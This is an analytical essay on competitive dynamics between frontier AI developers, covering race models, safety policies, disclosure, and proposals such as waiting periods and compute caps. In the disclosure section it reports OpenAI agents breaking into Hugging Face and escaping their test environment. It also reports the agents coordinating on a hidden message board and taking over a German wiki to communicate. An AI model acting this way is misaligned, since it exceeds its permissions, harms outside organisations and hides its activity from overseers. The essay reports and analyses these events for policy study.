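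Extra teams make the race slightly safer in one case, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that danger rises with the number of competitors. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each firm puts a larger share into speed as the number of firms grows. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect building artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if another firm caused a disaster, so it stays in for the chance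 of winning.

A summary from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, suggests that this is why some company leaders warn about AI and build it anyway. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, because a rule that slows everyone down relieves the pressure on each firm without making it fall behind. Amodei's behaviour fits this explanation, but it also fits the commercial self-interest that Karpf suspects.

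In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With only a few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because the firms spend some of them on safety.

### How much faster a race might go

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference competition makes. Three companies start with AI that automates machine learning engineering and continue until they have AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits the compute each may use for capability research to the level that is best for the three together, it takes 69 months and the risk is 4.1%.

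Two incentives make the companies go faster than the common rule would allow. A company that speeds up bears only part of the danger it adds, since a catastrophe would also ruin its competitors. It also improves its chance of winning the commercial prize. Gan concludes that the prize matters more. Removing the prize before the other incentive closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule when racing carries a 75% risk, and 69% of the gap when it carries a 25% risk.

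These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half their compute into capability research. In the model, impatience and the shared danger can explain only a small part of that speed, so Gan attributes the rest to the prize. But companies that thought the danger was small might race just as fast.

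### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues find that a race can become more dangerous when teams know where they stand. In their model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead doesn't know if cutting corners would win it the race or only add danger to a race it would have won anyway. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. It doesn't describe today's developers well, since they can compare their models on dozens of benchmarks.

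If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong teams are careful. The strongest team wins, so the danger is high only when every team is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the danger is high whenever the top two teams are close, however strong they are. When enmity is high and capabilities range widely, the top two are close more often than every team is weak, so public knowledge is more dangerous. But with two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, public knowledge is safer, with a risk of 42% compared with 56% when teams know only their own capability.

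In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, and call how reliably a higher score wins "decisiveness". A team whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time if decisiveness is 1, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the lead divided by enmity, as in the older model.

Luck usually makes a race safer, because cutting corners no longer guarantees a win. It also changes how information affects risk. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that level, close rivals gain too little from cutting corners, and a team that knows it is far behind may stop trying to win.

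It is unclear how decisive the contest between AI developers is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a contest to be highly decisive when a technology improves on an existing one and people can predict what more effort will achieve. Frontier AI seems to fit, since developers mostly improve known methods with more compute. But American companies have overtaken one another repeatedly in 2026, which suggests that luck still matters.

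Emery-Xu and colleagues also apply their model to history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the United States would give up competing, but the Americans had no proof of how far behind they were and rushed to build their own missiles. By 1961 they had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. The atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published their results. By 1942 the American government could forecast roughly when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily on the project. It went ahead with the first test although some of its scientists still worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, which their calculations had shown to be improbable.

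The bomb is a better example than the missile build-up, which shows that a government went faster, not that it took fewer precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose their cases to illustrate a model they had already built.

### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online between June 2024 and July 2025 and analysed the choices of 338, from 172 pairs. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

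Each participant played the role of a company competing with one other. In every round, each chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid more in that round, earning 2.4 units if the rival chose Safe and 2 if the rival chose Unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

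The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk. On average a race should last nine rounds, which gives these expected earnings:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe |
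|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61 each | 109 and 5 |
| 60% | 59 each | 27 each | 49 and 5 |
| 90% | 59 each | 7 each | 12 and 5 |

At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose Safe would earn more than eight times as much as two who always chose Unsafe. Yet participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 90% and 60% groups, and 64% of the time in the 10% group.

The rules may explain part of this, because a player needs to be only half a step ahead to win. Even in the most dangerous group, someone who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds against a rival who always chose Safe would take the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, and could expect about 99 units. Each player therefore has a strong reason to be slightly less safe than the other, much like the follower in Armstrong's model.

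Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found practically no difference between them. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured in an earlier task, didn't predict their choices either. The 10% group chose Unsafe somewhat more often, but the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. After adjusting for nationality and other characteristics, they found no significant effect of the maximum risk.

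The clearest pattern was that participants responded to their rivals' choices. Among those who had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For participants who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on these results.

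The experiment can't show that competition makes people take more risks, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group developing the technology alone. A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. People playing for a £2 prize may also behave differently from executives.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same game. The models behaved very differently from one another, and those that recalled the rules well were often poor at keeping track of the race. Changing the required answer format also changed their later choices. AI players therefore can't yet stand in for people in larger versions of the experiment.

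### Is there a finish line?

Armstrong's race ends when one team builds its AI, but the real contest may have no such end, as Anthropic expects.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race without a finish line. Two firms earn continuing profits, which rise with their own capability and fall with their rival's. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than AI can. Whenever the best model is more advanced than safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. Either firm can speed up, slow down or pause at any time.

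Whether they race depends on how large that risk is. Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress makes its profits grow at a rate of 2, its rival's progress shrinks them at a rate of 1, and safety research advances at half of full speed. If both firms slow down to the pace of safety research, each loses half of its net growth of 1, or 0.5. When the rate of disaster from racing is below 0.5, avoiding it isn't worth that loss, so they race. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses half of its own growth of 2, or 1. When the rate of disaster is above 1, slowing down alone is still worthwhile, so an all-out race can't last.

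Between 0.5 and 1, either outcome can persist. Both firms would prefer that they both go slowly, but neither can achieve that by slowing down alone. This result is more encouraging than that of Armstrong's model, because two selfish firms that fear the same disaster can sometimes restrain each other.

Information about rivals also has a different effect when firms can respond to it. If firms can keep new models secret for a while before deploying them, restraint is harder to sustain, since a firm that cheats can build a lead before the other notices. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level only once, so knowing about a rival only helps them decide whether to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to what they see, and the threat of a renewed race discourages cheating. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so their situation is probably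 closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model.

A race with no finish line also creates more chances for disaster. If each new generation of models carried a 5% risk of disaster, the risk over ten generations would be about 40%. The loser's work can be dangerous too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when either side could cause a disaster, both invest less in safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

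### Does safety always cost speed?

In the basic model, every increase in safety reduces capability by an equal amount. Some safety work, such as testing a finished model for months before using it, does slow a developer down, but other safety work improves the product. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of Armstrong's model on the forum LessWrong, argued that teams have to make AI safe in at least some respects for it to work in the real world. Better alignment can also make a model more useful to paying customers.

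The overlap is only partial. A model can be reliable enough to sell and still escape its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did.

Safety may also depend more on time than on money. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two players in which safety knowledge builds up at a fixed rate that neither can change. Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning happens without dedicated compute, and that extra compute speeds up the rest with diminishing returns. If this is right, a developer can't fully make up for lost months by spending more on safety, and racing is dangerous mainly because powerful AI arrives before people know how to control it.

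### Does the winner keep the prize?

In Armstrong's model, the leader has a reason to cut corners only because winning is worth much more than losing. So far, leads in AI, including Mythos Preview's, have faded quickly and brought much less than the prize in the model. Developers who expected this to continue would have less reason to hurry. Those who expect recursive self-improvement can reply that earlier leads faded because none had started that process, and that a lead that does start it may last.

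Sharing discoveries would shrink the prize further. If every company published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead, and in Gan's model the companies would slow down to the pace of the common rule. But companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, describes a narrower bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower gives up one kind of technology in return.

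### When customers or regulators reward safety

Suppose customers like safe models enough to make up for half of the competitiveness a team loses by being safe. A team's score is then its capability minus half its safety level, so the follower has to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, and the leader can be twice as safe. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety level rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If customers' preference for safe models more than made up for the loss, competition would push safety up instead of down, which is the "race to the top" that Anthropic hopes for.

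But customers reward only what they notice and care about. A business will notice if a model deletes its files, but it can't easily tell whether the model would resist being shut down. Many of the people a disaster would harm never bought the product.

A company could also gain from a credible promise to be careful. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one firm convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, its rivals respond by slowing down too. Such a promise is hard to make convincing because a company can usually revise its own policies.

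A regulator can enforce a minimum safety level for everyone. Suppose the law requires both teams in Armstrong's model to have a safety level of at least 0.7, and the lead is again 0.2. The leader can now choose 0.9, because the follower would have to go below 0.7 to overtake it. At full enmity, the risk of disaster falls from 80% to 10%. The minimum has to apply to the follower too, because otherwise the follower could cut its precautions and win.

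That result requires the regulator to measure how safe a model is, which nobody can yet do reliably. A regulator can more easily require a set amount of safety effort from companies, but this may achieve much less. In Gan's model, making every company spend a quarter of its compute on safety research lowers the risk only from 75% to 53.6%, because each company still gains from getting ahead. Gan expects the same weakness in the audits under the White House Accord.

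## How does competition shape what developers release and disclose?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can restrain each other only if each can see what the other is doing. Real developers decide how much to reveal. A company that has just trained a frontier model can sell it to everyone, offer it to selected customers, keep it for its own staff, or not mention that it exists.

| Choice | Gains against rivals | Losses against rivals |
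|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | Revenue, users, and a reputation that attracts staff and investors | Rivals can study the model and distil it |
| Offer to selected customers | Some revenue and feedback, with less risk of copying | Most of the market, if a rival releases something similar |
| Use internally and announce the results | A research tool that rivals lack, and some prestige | Sales, and rivals learn what is possible |
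| Use internally and say nothing | The same research tool, and surprise | Sales and prestige, and public trust if the secret gets out |

Developers release models mainly for the money. The next model will cost billions, and customers may go to whichever company sells a good model first. But competitors can begin distilling a model as soon as customers have access, so the developer's lead can start to shrink immediately. Holding a model back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, makes copying harder, but it also leaves outside researchers less able to find dangers the company has missed.

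A company is more tempted to keep a model to itself if the model speeds up AI research. Selling access lets rivals speed up their research too, and serving customers uses chips that the company could have used for its own experiments.

### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expects openness to be mostly good for society in the short term. His central concern is that, in the longer term, openness could make a race worse, with competitors accepting a higher risk of catastrophe to go faster.

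In Armstrong's model, publishing methods could raise the risk of disaster by shrinking the leader's lead. A leader with a lead of 0.4 over a completely hostile follower can maintain a safety level of 0.4 without falling behind, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader publishes methods that halve its lead, it can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

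In Gan's model, sharing slows companies down only because they share everything at once, which removes the prize for winning. Partial sharing narrows the gap between competitors but keeps the prize, so Bostrom's concern applies more directly to real companies, which share only some of their work.

The effect of openness also depends on who is being open. When a Chinese company that is behind American developers publishes its weights, it helps other followers catch up with it. This adds competitors but doesn't reduce the American lead over that company.

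Secrecy risks concentrating power instead. Krakovna (2016) notes in *Clopen AI* that many people fear giving only a few people the power to build artificial general intelligence and choose its values. Openness makes that less likely because it keeps anyone from getting far ahead, which also tightens the race. Someone who worries more about dictatorship than about accidents could reasonably prefer openness.

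Sharing safety findings is much easier to justify. Bostrom thinks openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good for both people alive now and future generations. A rival that copies a better way of monitoring its agents becomes less likely to cause a disaster that would hurt everyone, and it doesn't build more capable models much sooner. But better monitoring can let a company sell agents for riskier work, and a detailed account of a failure might reveal how the company trains its models or a trick that attackers could use.

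Anthropic tries to separate the two kinds of information in its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company may remove sensitive details, such as its training methods, from the public version. When an outside reviewer examines a report, they see almost everything and comment publicly on whether the missing parts matter. They are free to publish criticism of the company as long as they don't reveal trade secrets.

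Openness about capability is harder to judge, because it can tempt close rivals to cut corners on safety but can also help them check whether everyone is keeping to an agreed pace. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that in late November OpenAI published the history of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. OpenAI wants developers to use such scores to set shared limits.

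### What companies will do if a rival is careless

The three leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all take account of rivals in their safety policies. OpenAI does so in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Company | What it may do if a rival proceeds without similar safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Keep to its own safety plans, but not necessarily meet the stricter standards it recommends for the whole industry |
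| OpenAI (April 2025) | Relax its own requirements, after confirming that the risks have changed and announcing the adjustment |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Count the rival's public model when judging how much danger its own release would add |

OpenAI would also have to conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Critics still objected to the clause when it appeared, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. The clause may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

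Google reasons that releasing a model adds little risk if similarly capable models are already public with few safeguards. This makes sense for misuse, because a criminal who can already download an unguarded model gains little from another. But the reasoning fails for loss of control, because each additional model that resists correction adds to the danger. Google seems to recognise this, since it considers rivals' models when deciding whether its safeguards against misuse are sufficient, but its policy doesn't mention them in the equivalent test for models that could automate AI research.

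For both kinds of model, though, Google may treat its protection against theft as adequate if it matches what others do for similar models. If every company used that test, none would have a reason to improve. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter frontierrisk also criticises Google for relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

A developer can promise to stay safer than the least careful company and still lower its standards a long way. If three developers each score 8 out of 10 for safety and one drops to 4, the other two can drop to 5 without breaking that promise.

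### How Anthropic changed its promise

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build models outpaced its safety procedures. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reprints an August 2026 letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders quoted that commitment and demanded a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Stopping was the default, but a footnote let Anthropic lower its requirements if a less careful rival reached the same capabilities.

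Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy on 24 February. The new version separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever other companies do from its recommendations for the industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes had not yet arisen.

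The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay a model in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Roughly, these could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or help double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting if it loses its lead.
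- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay as needed to match their precautions.

Neither commitment covers the case Anthropic fears most, a close race in which one competitor is careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. This is close to the behaviour in Armstrong's model, where a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

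The second commitment also depends on information that rivals may keep secret. If a rival hides how it controls its best model, Anthropic can't have strong evidence that the model is safe, and the commitment doesn't apply. Amodei's plan for outside evaluators inside every company would help if the evaluators could publish what they find.

The research institute GovAI concludes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow. But GovAI worries that other developers will use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word and now expect it to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business.

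The old promise gave outsiders a simple rule to hold Anthropic to, though it would have been worth little if the company had dropped it the first time it became expensive. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but this doesn't oblige it to do so.

### Faster releases and less time to test

Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, about one a fortnight. The fourth was Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). In August the economist Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had extrapolated the trend to a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027. Releases haven't come close to that pace, but Hammond also made a point that doesn't depend on his forecast. Gaps between releases used to give researchers time to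 study a model and prepare for its risks before the next one arrived.

Some companies seem to have cut testing time. The Decoder describes reports from 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed automated tests to keep up. It also kept expert-led investigations. A review can become shorter without becoming worse if computers run the same tests faster, but automated tests mostly look for problems someone has already thought of.

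In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to repeat tests instead of improving them. After a model's first release, Google does another full assessment only if a new version is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for thinking the model safe. A quick series of releases could therefore rely on one full assessment and on judgements that the later versions had not changed enough to need another.

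None of this measures how much competition has reduced testing time. Even without close rivals, companies would want to release improvements quickly because customers pay for them.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly a release can follow a serious warning. In 2025, OpenAI promised to halt development of any model that reached a critical level until it had strong safeguards in place. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* and released the model two days later with additional safeguards.

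OpenAI gave outsiders almost four weeks' notice of the danger, more than a company worried only about its rivals would have given, and two days to dispute the final assessment. Between the notice and that assessment, it paused some training for two weeks to make its research systems more secure, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs during development. So a developer can accept delay and substantial expense while its rivals continue, though OpenAI did so only after a serious accident.

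The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Models that only insiders use

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that five days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Public benchmarks can't show how far a developer's unreleased models are ahead of its released ones. Hammond suspects that as releases speed up, new models will become "private by default".

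A model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI attributed the break-in at Hugging Face mainly to a research model that only a small number of its staff used and that the company never intended to release. Tests done just before release would therefore not have caught the problem.

Many of AI companies' rules take effect when they release a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with Californian and European law, applies to released models, but to internal ones only "in some cases". Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external use. For models that could automate AI research, it also requires safeguards for high-risk internal use, but not for further development. Anthropic recognises that, in the near term, sabotage by an AI is most plausible inside AI companies, where a model could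 influence how its successors are trained. If competition leads companies to keep their best models for internal use, rules that take effect at release will cover less of the risk.

### How OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face found the attackers before OpenAI knew that they were its own agents.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 11 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, which detects the attack and stops it |
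| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, which it has reported to law enforcement |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed reconstruction |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff tell a security conference that the origins went back to 7 May |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report, alongside an outside review |

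Tom's Hardware, summarising the Wall Street Journal, emphasises that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face who was behind the attack. OpenAI seems not to have known for most of that time. Paganini (2026), in *Reuters*, reports that OpenAI noticed the break-in only after Hugging Face had contained it and someone had alerted the FBI. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI itself was responsible. It realised this four days later, when it asked for help cancelling stolen passwords and keys and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly the next day, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* confirms.

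Competition may have contributed to OpenAI underestimating what its agents could do. Monitoring agents uses compute that could otherwise train better models, and OpenAI accepted the 20% overhead only after the incident. But a company without rivals might have made the same mistake.

OpenAI was slower than Hugging Face to give details, and it gave them under pressure. Executives at other AI companies demanded a fuller account, and Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman avoided journalists' questions on 23 July. The next day OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. By 29 July it had offered seven bullet points. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts these with Hugging Face's long reconstruction. Waiting has some merit, because Hugging Face later had to correct its account of how long the attack lasted and which datasets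 it involved (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*).

The conference talk in August revealed that OpenAI's agents had been working together for two months before the attack and had shared a hidden message board, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, to review only what happened between 7 and 13 July. Their analysis ran to 91 pages, more than twice the length of OpenAI's own (Fortune, 2026), but it didn't cover most of the period in which OpenAI could have noticed the problem but didn't.

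A separate incident is better evidence that a developer deliberately stayed silent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode in which its agents took over a German programming wiki and used it to exchange messages. Outside researchers discovered the episode.

OpenAI had procedures for reporting incidents to the authorities when the law requires it, but no formal policy for telling the public. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, admitted this to Axios in September and added that other companies had no such policy either. Later that month, OpenAI called for common incident-reporting protocols in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. In November, it included a section on disclosure in *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safety practices.

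There is little direct evidence that fear of competitors caused OpenAI's silences. It also had to consider lawsuits, a possible criminal investigation and its investors, which would have been reasons for caution even without rivals.

After OpenAI admitted its failure, Anthropic and Meta reviewed their own records and reported that their models had also reached real organisations during tests. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* describes such incidents across the industry as similar but less severe. Reporting second does less damage to a company's reputation, because the company no longer looks uniquely careless. The first company to report a problem takes most of the blame and may lose customers to a rival that hides the same problem. Legally requiring every developer to report serious incidents would reduce that disadvantage, provided that someone could detect failures to report.

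## How could AI development be slowed, and how much time would each method buy?

A slower pace makes AI safer only if people use the extra time well. This is why Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first demanded one. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people in any serious way, and Amodei compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes the risk would fall greatly if a slowdown gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment.

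The 2023 demand came from an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, which asked for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories wanted developers to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. Amodei's comparison addresses only part of their case. Researchers may need a capable model to study deception, but training auditors, securing a data centre and passing a law don't require one, and all of these can take years. In late 2026, outside evaluators were only just starting work inside Anthropic.

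Other critics think a year or two is far too little. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, because nobody is close to knowing with high confidence how to align AI that far surpasses people. He would pause AI research as soon as possible. Amodei rejects such a temporary halt and asks for pacing, which means continuing to improve frontier models, but more slowly than one could.

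### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They were not yet asking anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among the companies that a slowdown might soon be needed, but that none of them could risk starting one alone.

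Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September and said that companies must slow down now. He wrote that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that more capable agents could repeat the attack on Hugging Face, and that within six to 12 months such agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

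His plan has three steps. First, companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman and Elon Musk also supported a slower pace, but agreeing on a method proved harder. In October, Altman explained to OpenAI's staff three proposals the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*.

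In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a way of pacing frontier AI development. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next training run and would try out a short waiting period.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators don't slow development by themselves. They have roughly the same access as employees, which they use to check whether the company is keeping its promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei considers them essential for verifying any commitment to slow down, since a rival can't tell from outside whether a company is holding a new model back from its own researchers.

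A company could still hide a project from its evaluators. Employees hear about sensitive work from colleagues, but an evaluator with the same permissions may not know where to look. A company that invited its evaluators can also ask them to leave. Amodei therefore wants the law to require evaluators at every frontier company, and Lifland agrees.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period slows recursive self-improvement directly. When a developer finishes a significantly more capable model, it must wait a fixed time before using that model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a government agency extend this considerably. Anthropic's own waiting period lasts 14 days, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

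The rule delays a developer more when new models speed up research more. Suppose a new model would double the speed of research, but the developer has to wait 60 days before using it. In those 60 days, its researchers make as much progress as they would in 30 days with the new model, so they lose 30 days. If the new model would make research five times faster, they make only as much progress as they would in 12 days with it, so they lose 48 days. The developer loses a similar amount of time whenever it builds a much better model.

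Much depends on what counts as "significantly greater". A developer could improve its model in many small steps, none of them large enough to trigger the delay. It could also use the new model for work that helps train the next one, but describe that work as safety research or product development. Even honest testing might give researchers ideas for the next model, because someone who asks the new model how to fix a training problem can't forget the answer. An evaluator could check the logs of who used the model and for what tasks, but would often have to judge the purpose of the work.

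### Caps on research compute

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips. A cap on research compute limits how much computing power a developer may use to make models more capable and leaves the rest for customers or safety work. The AI Futures Project prefers this method to judging each model's safety. In Gan's model of three racing companies, a common cap stretched development from 18 months to 69, which suggests that a strict cap could delay development by years. The result assumes that every company obeys the cap.

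Limiting research compute is different from limiting the size of a single training run, the measure many governments have used to decide which models to regulate. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (early 2025), Caputo warned that this measure was becoming less effective because companies were improving their models by giving them more time to reason about each question instead of training larger ones. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that developers use large amounts of compute for distillation and for generating artificial training data, which the usual count often leaves out. A cap on compute for all capability research would include these uses.

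The main way a company could get around such a cap is by recording capabilities research as safety work, since an experiment that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable. It could also rent chips that its auditors don't know about. Even a company that obeys the cap keeps advancing if it learns to get more from each chip, so a regulator might have to keep lowering the cap to hold the pace steady.

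### Blocking models without a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under this method, a developer that can't make a convincing case for a model is barred from training it further, using it internally or releasing it. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block releases and internal use.

Blocking only a model's release would do little to slow research. The export controls that the US government put on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June restricted who could use the models but didn't stop Anthropic from training their successors. Blocking training or internal use could delay development much longer, but nobody can predict how long because the delay depends on how strong an argument the agency requires. There would be no delay if it accepted weak arguments, but demanding near-certainty could stop development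 for years.

Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects constant disputes over how to use it, because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. A company knows far more about its model than the agency does and will choose the evidence that helps its case. But the method slows development only where there is a reason to, so a careful developer could move faster than a fixed waiting period or compute cap would allow.

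### Delaying a training run

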